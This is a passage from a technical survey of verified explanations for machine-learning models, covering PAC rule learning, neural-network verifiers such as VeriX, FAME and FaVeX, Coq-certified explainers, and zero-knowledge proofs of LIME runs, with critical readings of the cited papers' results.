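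*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) addresses features that matter only in combination. The Spectral Explainer, its algorithm, looks for one set of at most k features that accounts for the model's predictions in general. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set it finds has an error within ε of the best possible. The tests include models whose output depends on whether the number of hidden features equal to 1 is even or odd, which generalises the two-feature example. Because the set is the same for all inputs, it can't replace an anchor for a single prediction.

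### Rules found by a constraint solver

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) gives a solver only a sample of inputs and the model's predictions for them. The solver searches for the explanation of at most k features that best fits this sample. Each candidate explanation becomes a rule that predicts f(x) for inputs that match it and the opposite class for all others. The loss of a rule is the probability that its prediction differs from the model's on a random input.

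This approach comes with a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". If the sample has at least

m = (2/ε²) · (k · ln d + ln(2/δ))

inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule that the solver finds has a loss within ε of the smallest possible. The term k · ln d is the price of choosing among about dᵏ rules on the basis of the same sample. For d = 60, k = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is about 4,800. With 1,000 samples, the tolerance ε grows to 0.22. Other surrogates allow similar guarantees. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) bounds the fidelity of decision trees extracted from BERT-based language models, and *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates the accuracy of small trees to within ±ε.

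The loss is 1 minus the rule's fidelity, so a small loss doesn't guarantee high precision. In the loan model, "high income" and "high income and no default" are each wrong on one application in eight. Their losses are equal, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the second rule, although only the second guarantees approval.

Koriche and colleagues connect the two measures with a lemma, which says that an explanation's error rate (1 minus its precision), averaged over all inputs x, is no larger than the loss. As stated, the lemma seems to be wrong. An apparent counterexample is a model that approves only applicants who meet all three of its conditions, with eight equally likely applications and explanations of at most two features.

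- For the one approved applicant, the best rule names two of the conditions. It is wrong on one application in eight, but one of the two applicants who match it is refused, so its error rate is 1/2.
- For each of the seven refused applicants, the best rule names no feature and always predicts refusal. It is also wrong on one application in eight, and its error rate is 1/8.

The average error rate is 11/64, or about 0.17, while every rule has a loss of 0.125. The proof of the lemma averages as if all inputs shared one explanation, but the solver chooses a new explanation for each input. The same step is valid for Blanc and colleagues because all their explanations come from a single tree.

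A weaker relation does hold for each input. The error rate is at most the loss divided by the probability that an input matches the explanation. Under a uniform distribution, an explanation that fixes five yes/no features matches one input in 32, so a loss of 0.01 still allows an error rate of 0.32. Koriche and colleagues warn that their bound holds only on average and that the error can be much larger for a single input.

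Koriche and colleagues measured error rates directly in their experiments, so the results don't depend on the lemma. They trained a neural network on each of 25 public datasets, explained 100 predictions per dataset with at most five features, and estimated the error rates from 1,000 uniformly random inputs. They compared Anchors with two versions of their method and did not test LIME. One version, Cop, minimises the full loss. The other, Sat, is faster because it counts only mistakes on samples with a different prediction. The table shows six of the datasets and the average over all 25.

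| Dataset | Error rate, Cop | Error rate, Sat | Error rate, Anchors | Seconds, Cop | Seconds, Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| compas | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 60.0 | 0.2 |
| credit approval | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 60.0 | 3.0 |
| adult census | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 60.1 | 18.0 |
| nomao | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 60.1 | 15.5 |
| primary tumor | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 60.0 | 33.0 |
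| average of all 25 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.51 | | |

Cop had a lower error rate than Anchors on all 25 datasets, and Sat did on all except nomao. Anchors took less than a second per explanation, while Cop reached the 60-second limit on most datasets, and the solver then returned the best rule it had found. The PAC guarantee assumes an optimal rule, so it doesn't cover those runs.

The gap between the methods is probably an unfair measure of Anchors. Koriche and colleagues note that its rules sometimes predicted a different class from the one the network gave x, which explains error rates as high as 0.97. Anchors is supposed to explain the network's prediction, so the mismatch suggests a problem in how the experiment used it.

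The error rates for Cop, Sat and Anchors may describe how the networks respond almost entirely to inputs that cannot occur. Koriche and colleagues cut each column of a dataset into three bins and appear to have used one yes/no feature per bin. This would give iris, which has four measurements, 12 features, the smallest number they report. A real record has exactly one "yes" among the three features of a column. If the test inputs set every feature to "yes" or "no" at random, a column meets this condition with probability 3/8. With 20 columns, which give the average of 60 features, only about three random inputs in a billion meet it in every column.

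## Larger networks: explanations built by neural network verifiers

In 2021, according to La Malfa and colleagues, solvers could repair explanations from LIME or Anchors only for boosted trees, and model counters, which measure how often the explanations hold, worked only on BNNs. Their own method worked on small text classifiers, but no method could yet handle ordinary image networks. Researchers have since proved explanations correct for image networks with more than 200,000 neurons, though they build these explanations from scratch instead of starting from LIME or Anchors.

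### Why each method fits only some models

A proof needs an exact translation of the model into a form a solver accepts, and the solver has to finish. Boosted trees and BNNs meet both conditions at moderate sizes.

A network with ReLU neurons also has an exact translation, but each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and a solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) note in *VERIX* that earlier work on formal explanations handled only very simple networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that told two digits apart.

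Limiting the perturbations removes many of these cases. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 for the original image and stays between 2.8 and 3.2 when every free pixel changes by at most ε. The neuron then always passes its input on, so the solver can ignore the other case. The solver must consider both cases only for neurons whose input can cross zero. A smaller ε leaves fewer of these neurons, but the guarantee then covers a smaller range of perturbations.

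### VeriX: testing one pixel at a time

Wu and colleagues' program VeriX applies the deletion procedure to images, with Marabou as the verifier. VeriX frees a pixel if Marabou proves that the prediction can't change when this pixel and those already freed vary by up to ε. Otherwise the pixel stays fixed and joins the explanation.

If Marabou settles every query, the result is a subset-minimal robust explanation. Wu and colleagues call it "optimal", but La Malfa and colleagues had used that word for the explanation with the lowest total cost. Each pixel in the explanation also comes with a counterexample, an image that the network classifies differently once that pixel is free to vary. For a handwritten "1", these images show which pixels rule out an "8", a "5" or a "2". Many of these pixels lie in the black background, because the network relies on the absence of strokes there.

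The order in which VeriX tests pixels greatly affects the size of the explanation. VeriX first changes each pixel on its own and records how much the network's confidence drops, then tests the pixels in order from the smallest drop to the largest. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order.

The explanation also depends on ε. For one image of a "0", it was empty at ε = 1%, because no change that small could alter the prediction. An empty explanation therefore means that ε is too small to show what the network relies on. At ε = 100%, where a free pixel can take any value, Wu and colleagues could still free some pixels, and the guarantee for those pixels is as strong as that of an abductive explanation over all inputs.

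VeriX also works for networks that output a number. Wu and colleagues applied it to a network that uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway. The explanation then guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance.

### How VeriX compares with Anchors and LIME

Wu and colleagues compared the three tools on MNIST and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. They set ε to 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB. The table gives averages.

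| Tool | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, seconds | GTSRB, pixels | GTSRB, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

VeriX produced the smallest explanations but took many times longer. Its explanations are smaller than those from Anchors partly because VeriX can select single pixels, while Anchors selects whole patches of an image.

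Wu and colleagues also tested the anchors' robustness. They kept each anchor's patches, laid other images from the dataset over the rest, and counted an anchor as robust only if the prediction never changed. With ten altered images per anchor, 85% of the MNIST anchors and 72% of the GTSRB anchors passed. With 1,000, the figures fell to 37% for MNIST and 15% for GTSRB. They list VeriX as 100% robust on both datasets. They left LIME out of this test because robustness isn't its main goal.

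These percentages measure different things. The 100% for VeriX follows from its proof, which covers changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel, while the anchors were tested on an entirely different background. Wu and colleagues report no such test for VeriX's explanations.

The test is also stricter than the precision guarantee of Anchors. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would survive ten random changes with probability 0.60 and a hundred with probability 0.006. Since 52% of the MNIST anchors survived a hundred, many must have had a precision far above 0.95. The experiment confirms that most anchors have counterexamples among images with other backgrounds, but it doesn't show that they fell short of the precision threshold.

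### Why an incomplete verifier gives larger explanations

A complete verifier always either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. An incomplete one may also return "unknown" because its bounds are too loose or it has run out of time. When that happens, VeriX keeps the pixel fixed, just as La Malfa and colleagues' program can keep a word. VeriX's explanation therefore remains sound but may contain pixels that don't affect the prediction.

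Loose bounds can leave an irrelevant pixel in an explanation. In a small invented network, for example, the predicted class leads its rival by 1 + u − v, where the neurons u and v both output the value of the same pixel. The pixel has no effect because u and v always cancel out. But if the pixel can range from 0 to 2, simple interval bounds let u and v vary independently over that range, so the lead appears to fall as low as −1. A verifier with only these bounds can't prove that the prediction is stable, so the pixel stays in the explanation.

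Methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN instead bound each neuron by linear functions of the pixels, so u and v would cancel here. These bounds are inexact for neurons whose input can cross zero, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou's complete search with DeepPoly, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. The average GTSRB explanation grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, because DeepPoly's bounds alone settled most queries at the much smaller ε used there.

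DeepPoly also made it possible to explain larger networks. A complete search had taken 3.6 hours per image for a modest convolutional network on GTSRB. With DeepPoly, VeriX explained a network with 106,416 ReLU neurons in 2.4 hours. These explanations are robust, but nobody knows how many of their pixels are unnecessary.

### FAME: freeing many pixels at once

VeriX needs at least one query per pixel, and each query depends on the results of the earlier ones. Testing all pixels separately and freeing every pixel that passes would be faster but unsound. If the predicted class leads by 5 and each of two pixels can lower the lead by 3, either pixel can vary alone without changing the prediction, but varying both can reverse it.

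*FAME*, which researchers at Airbus, IRT Saint-Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem presented in 2026, solves this by adding up the pixels' effects. For each rival class i, CROWN computes a linear function that is never smaller than the rival's lead over the predicted class c:

f_i(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ W_i · x′ + w_i, for every image x′ in the domain.

Let b_i be the value of the right-hand side for the original image x, and let c_ij be the most that pixel j can add to it by varying within its limits. FAME can free a whole set of pixels A if

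b_i + Σ c_ij ≤ 0 for every rival i, where the sum runs over the pixels j in A.

Each rival's −b_i works like a budget, and each freed pixel uses up part of it. Finding the largest set of pixels that stays within every budget is a version of the knapsack problem that is easy with one rival class and NP-hard with several. FAME therefore uses a greedy rule. It calculates the largest share of any budget that each pixel would use, then frees the pixels with the smallest shares first.

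| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing pixel 2 would bring the first total to 12, so it stays fixed. In the experiments, one round of the greedy rule came within nine pixels of the best possible set on average and took about a tenth as long as an exact optimiser.

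Bounds that must hold while every pixel varies are loose. FAME tightens them by assuming that at most m pixels vary at once, so it can free at most m pixels in that round. It then recomputes the bounds for the pixels already free plus m others, and repeats this until it can't free another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time, until CROWN's bounds can't justify freeing any more, although a stronger verifier might. The paper calls the result an abstract minimal explanation.

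### How far FAME's explanations are from minimal

FAME attacks its own explanation to estimate how many unnecessary pixels remain. It lets one more pixel vary along with those already free and searches for an image that changes the prediction. If it finds one, that pixel has to stay; otherwise, the pixel may or may not be necessary. The number of pixels in doubt is an upper limit on how many the explanation could lose. VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX that tests pixels in batches, can then examine the pixels in doubt with Marabou.

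The table gives averages for four networks, with ε at 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. The last two columns show the explanation after VeriX+ has examined the pixels in doubt, and the total time.

| Network | VeriX+ alone, pixels | VeriX+ alone, seconds | FAME, pixels | FAME, seconds | Pixels in doubt | FAME then VeriX+, pixels | FAME then VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 44.2 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
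| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 104.1 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 219.6 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

*FAME* gives the average distance to minimality on the two MNIST networks as 44 and 104 pixels. These seem to be worst-case figures, because VeriX+ then removed an average of fewer than one pixel from the first network's explanations and about nine from the second's. On the convolutional GTSRB network, VeriX+ removed none of the 220 pixels in doubt. The averages don't show whether all of them were necessary or Marabou could not settle the queries.

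On three of the four networks, FAME's explanations were smaller than VeriX+'s even before the exact step. This is possible because VeriX+'s explanations are at best subset-minimal, not the smallest possible. On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations were larger, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller.

For that network, explanations averaged 243 pixels after a single round of the greedy rule but 333 after the full procedure. Further rounds can only shrink an explanation by freeing more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images. If so, the comparison with VeriX+ may also use averages over different images.

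These networks are small, and the fully connected ones have only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The researchers therefore also tried ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and two linear ones and classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. On this network, VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

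For the complete procedure, however, the paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels, even though the procedure's additional step can't reduce the number of freed pixels. The explanation keeps about 550 or 780 pixels, depending on which average is right. A reader learns little from knowing that more than half of a photograph is enough to determine the prediction.

### FaVeX: separating undecided pixels from the rest

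An explanation can be large because the network uses many pixels or because the verifier left many queries undecided, and standard robust explanations don't show which. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026) reports an extreme case, a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, hours of computation per image produced no counterexamples, so every pixel in the resulting explanations was included because the verifier had failed to decide a query.

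The paper proposes verifier-optimal robust explanations, which sort the pixels into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the prediction;
- counterfactuals, for which it has found a counterexample;
- unknowns, for which it has reached no decision.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. The main change from VeriX is that after an undecided query, FaVeX, the paper's algorithm, lets the pixel keep varying in all later queries instead of fixing it. Counterexamples are easier to find with more pixels free.

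A tiny network for breast cancer data with nine features illustrates this. The standard procedure proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and runs out of time on 7 and 9. FaVeX leaves feature 7 free after the timeout and then finds counterexamples for 8 and 9. The explanation grows from three features to four, but the number of undecided features falls from two to one.

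The guarantee applies only when the counterfactuals and the unknowns are both held fixed. If only the counterfactuals are fixed, the invariants and the unknowns can vary together, and the verifier couldn't decide that case. The researchers consider the counterfactuals the most informative pixels, but a counterexample for one of them doesn't prove that the pixel was needed. The counterexample for feature 8 may also change feature 7, and that change might have been enough without feature 8. This can't happen with a complete verifier, because it leaves no unknowns, and the definition is then the same as that of an ordinary subset-minimal robust explanation.

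The researchers compared the two definitions on a three-layer network with about 25,000 neurons and 218,000 parameters and on the seven-layer network with 230,000 neurons and 17.2 million parameters. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

| Network | Dataset | ε | Standard, pixels | Standard, minutes | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Verifier-optimal, minutes |
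|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 247.8 | 45 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 |
| 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461.0 | 150 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 19 |
| 7 layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 452.0 | 239 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 74 |
| 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 730.7 | 425 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 109 |

The new definition hardly changed the total size of the explanations, but it took a quarter to a third of the time or less. About half or more of the pixels now had a counterexample. The explanations were still very large, covering 58% of an MNIST image and 72% of a CIFAR-10 image for the seven-layer network.

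### Where FaVeX saves time

FaVeX starts with large batches of pixels and halves a batch whenever the verifier can't prove that all its pixels can vary. Once a single pixel fails, it tests the rest one at a time, because later batches are unlikely to pass. It also reuses work from earlier queries. Its verifier uses branch and bound, splitting a query it can't settle into two easier ones according to whether some neuron's input is negative. Because the next query differs by only a pixel or so, FaVeX can start from the same splits.

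It speeds up the search for counterexamples in a similar way. The search starts from the image that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous query and varies only the newly freed pixels.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 neurons, batch testing alone took 477 seconds per explanation. Reusing the splits lowered this to 275 seconds, the new counterexample search to 55, and switching to single pixels to 30. The gains were smaller on the seven-layer network, where FaVeX cut the time for an MNIST image from 153 minutes to 74. Reusing splits didn't help there, probably because a split is less likely to be useful again when there are so many neurons.

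The order in which the search considers pixels also greatly affects the size of an explanation. FaVeX ranks each pixel by the lead the verifier can guarantee when only that pixel varies. On the same traffic-sign network, this order gave explanations of 287 pixels on average, compared with 852 with VeriX's order. Both sets of explanations are sound, so an explanation's size can depend on the search at least as much as on the network.

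### Explanations aimed at one rival class

In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues save time by considering only one rival class, which the user names. They argue that some mistakes matter more than others, since mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is worse than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their program, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the rival's score. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without the rival overtaking the predicted class. This takes about ten queries for an MNIST image. ViTaX took 12 seconds per image, compared with 700 for VeriX.

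ViTaX's explanation lists the pixels that may change, while VeriX's lists the pixels that must stay the same, so their sizes aren't comparable. On MNIST, ViTaX highlighted 121 pixels on average and VeriX 472, but ViTaX's guarantee requires the other 663 pixels to keep their values and excludes only one rival class. A weaker solver can prove less, which makes ViTaX's list shorter and VeriX's longer. Wang and colleagues treat a shorter list as better, so a low score for ViTaX in their tables can come from a weak solver.

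For their largest network, a residual network for MNIST with 693,802 parameters, explaining each image took about a minute. For this and similar networks, they used a solver called CP-Star, which may not provide proofs. On a smaller network, CP-Star allowed 130.3 pixels to vary on average, while an exact solver allowed 129.7. If both averages cover the same images, CP-Star accepted at least one set of pixels that the exact solver rejected.

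### The limits of network size and type

The largest network for which any of these four papers reports proved explanations has seven layers and 17.2 million parameters. Verifiers can't generally handle networks this large, but its developers had trained this one specifically to be easy to verify. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* calls such networks small compared with those used in many real applications, although an explanation already takes an hour or more.

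None of the four papers tests a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can have billions of parameters. FaVeX covers feedforward networks with ReLU neurons. According to the paper, other architectures will first need better verifiers, and text may require substantial changes because words are discrete. FAME requires less, only sound linear bounds on the outputs, but these bounds are already loose for seven layers and would free few pixels in a much deeper network.

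### Starting from an anchor

None of the four papers uses its verifier to validate or repair an explanation from LIME or Anchors. Wu and colleagues tested anchors only by sampling, and Wang and colleagues used modified versions of both tools as baselines. The existing methods would need little change to repair explanations, though, because VeriX and FaVeX accept any order of pixels and FAME accepts any list of pixels that it may free.

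Suppose Anchors has returned a few patches of an image. A verifier can check them with one query that fixes the pixels in those patches and lets all others vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that the prediction is stable, the anchor is sufficient within that range, and the program can then remove unnecessary patches. If it doesn't, the program can apply the deletion procedure to the pixels outside the anchor and add those it can't free. To drop parts of the anchor as well, as XPlainer does, the program would test the anchor's pixels last.

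The program could also work with whole patches. FAME already frees the three colour values of a pixel together, and a patch is a larger group of values. An image with 50 patches would need at most about 50 queries instead of one per pixel, and the repaired explanation would consist of the same patches the user saw before. For LIME, someone would still have to decide how many of the weighted patches count as the explanation.

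With an incomplete verifier, the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" no longer cover every case. A failed validation proves an anchor insufficient only if the verifier returns a counterexample. If the verifier times out, the anchor may still be sufficient, and the repair may add unnecessary patches. A program should report such anchors as undecided, much as FaVeX does with single pixels.

A verified repair would also not cover the changes on which Anchors bases its own claim. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an anchor explained why a network recognised a "keep right" sign. When the anchor was placed on a different background, the network classified the image as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence. A proof at ε = 0.5%, the value they used for traffic signs, covers only changes too small to see, so the repaired anchor could still fail on that image.

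## Checking that the explainer itself ran correctly

To check an explanation against a model, a person needs the model, or at least unrestricted access to query it. A loan applicant usually has neither, because the lender keeps the model secret, runs the explainer itself, and sends the applicant the result. The explanation may be wrong because the explainer has a bug, or because the lender ran it on a different model, chose convenient settings, or made the explanation up. A proof about the code can rule out bugs, and a cryptographic proof can show that the lender ran the stated program on the model it uses. If the lender offers neither proof, applicants can only pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions.

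### Bugs and disputed definitions

Explainers that use solvers can have bugs too. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues tested PyXAI, the library that can apply constraints between a tree's thresholds, and reported many incorrect explanations. In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug. When a random forest's trees split evenly between two classes, PyXAI didn't apply the tie-break rule properly, which made some explanations incorrect. They have fixed this and say such cases are infrequent.

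They attribute most of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions. In their example, a forest decides whether a patient can have a medication. It approves patients over 5 who are either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, Huang and colleagues look for a minimal set of the patient's own feature values, and "age 25" alone is sufficient. PyXAI looks for a minimal set of the conditions that the trees test. It finds "over 5 and at most 30" and also "over 5 and unvaccinated". Huang and colleagues count the second as an error because it includes vaccination status when age alone is sufficient. Under PyXAI's definition, "unvaccinated" is necessary there because "over 5" alone would also cover a vaccinated 40-year-old, whom the forest refuses. Both definitions are reasonable, but a proof that an explainer is correct has to use one of them.

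### An explainer with a machine-checked proof

In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) used the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify algorithms that explain monotonic classifiers. They then computed explanations with a program extracted from the proofs, so nobody had to translate the verified algorithms into code by hand.

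*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) calls a classifier monotonic if raising a feature's value never lowers the class, given an order on the values and on the classes. The loan model is one example.

For such a classifier, the deletion procedure doesn't need a solver. The version in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) keeps two copies of the input. To test whether a feature can be removed, it gives that feature its lowest value in one copy and its highest value in the other, and runs the classifier on both. Every input that matches the remaining features lies between the two copies. If both copies receive the original class, so does every input between them, and the feature stays out. Otherwise, the procedure restores the feature.

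For the applicant with a high income, no past default and no guarantor, it runs as follows.

- Without "no guarantor", the low copy is the original application and the high copy has a guarantor. The lender approves both, so the value goes.
- Without "no default", the low copy has a default and no guarantor. The lender refuses it, so the value stays.
- Without "high income", the lender refuses the low copy again, and this value stays too.

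The result, "high income and no default", matches the solver's and took two predictions per feature. The method is valid only if the classifier is monotonic. A proof about the algorithm can't establish that a particular neural network is monotonic, and ordinary training doesn't ensure it. Hurault and Marques-Silva also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers.

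Little other work of this kind exists. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) studied how to list the explanations of a prediction, again for monotonic classifiers. The software project *random forest fxai* has a random forest explainer with a correctness proof in Coq, but its developers describe the project as work in progress.

Nobody seems to have published a formally verified implementation of LIME or Anchors. For Anchors, the natural theorem to prove would be that the rule it returns reaches the precision threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues proved a comparable statement about random sampling for their model counter, so this looks feasible. A developer would first have to decide which version of Anchors to verify, since the released program perturbs text differently than the 2018 paper describes. For LIME, the theorem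 could be that the weights minimise the stated error on the samples. A cryptographic protocol now establishes something close to this for individual runs.

### Proving a LIME run without revealing the model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that must explain why it refused a loan. An applicant could use an honest explanation to prove discrimination in court, so the bank has a reason to send one that nobody can contest. Because its model is confidential, the bank could compute the prediction with one model and the explanation with another, or replace the model after an audit.

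ExpProof prevents this with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a string that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes before any applications arrive. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the bank can't find different weights that match it.

The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone with secret data convince others that the data meet a stated condition without revealing anything else about the data. Here the bank proves that it knows weights that match the published commitment and produce the stated prediction and LIME explanation for this applicant. If the bank has no such weights, its chance of producing a proof that passes is negligible. The applicant checks the proof with a short computation. The model's architecture is public, but the applicant learns nothing about the weights beyond what the prediction and explanation already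 reveal. All applicants have to check against the same published commitment, or the bank could use a different model for each.

### What had to change in LIME

Producing a zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly takes far more computation than running the program, and the available software handles only whole numbers and a limited set of operations. Yadav and colleagues therefore changed several steps of LIME.

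LIME's samples are random, so a bank could run it repeatedly and keep the explanation it prefers. In ExpProof, the bank commits to a secret random number in advance, and the applicant sends another with the application. The sum of the two is the key for a hash function, a fixed scrambling procedure whose outputs look random. These outputs determine the samples, so neither side can steer the selection. The proof covers the whole calculation.

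The software has no exponential function, so the proof checks each distance weight against a table of precomputed values. Yadav and colleagues also tried leaving the weights out.

**Predictions.** The proof has to show that the model's output on every sample came from the committed weights.

**The linear fit.** Repeating the whole Lasso optimisation inside a proof would be very slow. The bank instead solves it outside and proves that its solution is close to the best one. If the matrix X holds n samples, y the model's outputs and w the weights of the linear model, Lasso minimises

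l(w) = ‖Xw − y‖² / (2n) + α · (sum of the absolute values in w).

Optimisation theory supplies a second function,

g(v) = −n‖v‖² / 2 − v · y,

which never exceeds the minimum of l, provided that every entry of Xᵀv lies between −α and α. The bank supplies a suitable v along with w. If l(w) − g(v) is at most ε, then l(w) is within ε of the minimum. Suppose there is a single sample with X = 1 and y = 1, and α is 0.5. With v = −0.5, g is 0.375. The best weight, w = 0.5, has an error of exactly 0.375, so the gap is zero. A weight of 0.6 has an error of 0.38, and with the tolerance of 0.001 that Yadav and colleagues used, the proof would fail.

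The tolerance allows larger errors in the weights than it seems to. Samples in the experiments had a standard deviation of 0.2 in each feature. Without distance weights, moving one non-zero weight by t from its best value raises l by about 0.02t², so an explanation with one weight off by about 0.22 can still pass. If two features have similar weights, a bank could use this slack to change which one ranks higher. Yadav and colleagues point out that the tolerance has to be public, and that ideally the applicant or a regulator would set it.

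ExpProof uses a slightly modified version of LIME. It fits the linear model to raw feature values instead of the bins LIME normally uses for tabular data, and it reports the K largest Lasso weights instead of refitting the selected features by least squares. It also rounds the model's weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Proof times and model sizes

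Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets, including *adult* and *german*, using neural networks with two layers of 16 neurons, or about 700 parameters. LIME drew 300 samples and listed five features. On a server with 64 processors, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most about 13 kilobytes. For random forests of five or six trees, the version they recommend took about two minutes.

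That version samples from a normal distribution and drops the distance weights. Dropping them hardly affected fidelity, probably because the weights were almost equal. With LIME's default bandwidth and samples this close to the input, a typical sample has about 93% of the input's weight.

To see how the time grows, they proved the parts of the computation separately for deeper networks with 16 neurons per layer. The table gives the times in seconds, with their sum in the last column.

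| Hidden layers | Sampling | Linear fit | Predictions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.5 | 59.6 | 42.2 | 125.3 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 60.3 | 108.2 | 192.7 |
| 20 | 24.5 | 60.7 | 179.0 | 264.2 |
| 40 | 25.6 | 62.3 | 319.5 | 407.4 |

The sum for two layers is higher than the 1.5 minutes for a complete proof, perhaps because proving the parts separately repeats some work. Only the predictions take longer as the network grows, by roughly seven seconds per layer. The 40-layer network has only about 11,000 parameters. The largest network in the scaling tests, with 20 layers of 64 neurons, has about 81,000.

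Proofs of single predictions exist for much larger models. Yadav and colleagues cite a proof time of 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the 300 predictions for one LIME explanation would take 75 hours, and proving LIME's usual 5,000 would take 1,250 hours, unless the proofs could share work.

### A correct computation is not a faithful explanation

ExpProof proves that the bank computed the explanation as agreed. It does not prove that the linear model agrees with the bank's model, or that the listed features force the prediction. All of LIME's weaknesses remain, so an explanation can have a proof and still have poor fidelity.

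The proof could include a fidelity estimate, but this would need fresh samples, and the prediction for each one would also have to be proved. CLIME's threshold test, for example, took 459 samples with the settings given earlier, so including it would more than double the number of predictions to prove.

One common failure occurs when an input is so far from the boundary between the classes that all the samples around it receive the same class, and the linear model has no difference to fit. Yadav and colleagues offer a variant for this case, called BorderLIME. It takes equal steps from the input in several random directions until the class changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. Its explanations were at least as faithful as those of ordinary LIME and sometimes better. But they describe the model's behaviour at the boundary, which may be far from the applicant, and the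 proofs took 4.9 minutes instead of 1.2.

A bank can also cheat before it commits, by building a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built, which uses race for real people and a harmless feature for LIME's artificial samples. Every proof would pass, but an explanation could still name the harmless feature. Yadav and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the bank trained its model honestly and that LIME's settings were chosen honestly. They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training, which other researchers have studied.

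Some explanations with stronger guarantees might take less work to prove. For a monotonic model, two predictions are enough to show that a set of features is sufficient, compared with 300 for LIME. But the bank would also have to prove that its secret model is monotonic.

### What outsiders can learn from decisions and explanations

Applicants can still compare their explanations and decisions without a commitment or a proof from the lender. If one receives the explanation "approved because of high income" and another with a high income was refused, the explanation isn't sufficient. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how many cases an auditor, such as a regulator or a group of users, needs for such comparisons to work.

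They treat a local explanation of an input x as a region R around x together with a simple classifier g that should agree with the model f inside it. For an anchor, R contains the inputs that meet the rule's conditions, and g always predicts the class of x. For LIME, g is roughly a linear classifier on a neighbourhood of x. The local loss is

P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ lies in R ),

where x′ comes from the distribution of real inputs. An anchor's local loss is thus 1 minus its precision under that distribution, and the probability of R is its coverage. The smallest such probability over all inputs is the explainer's locality, λ.

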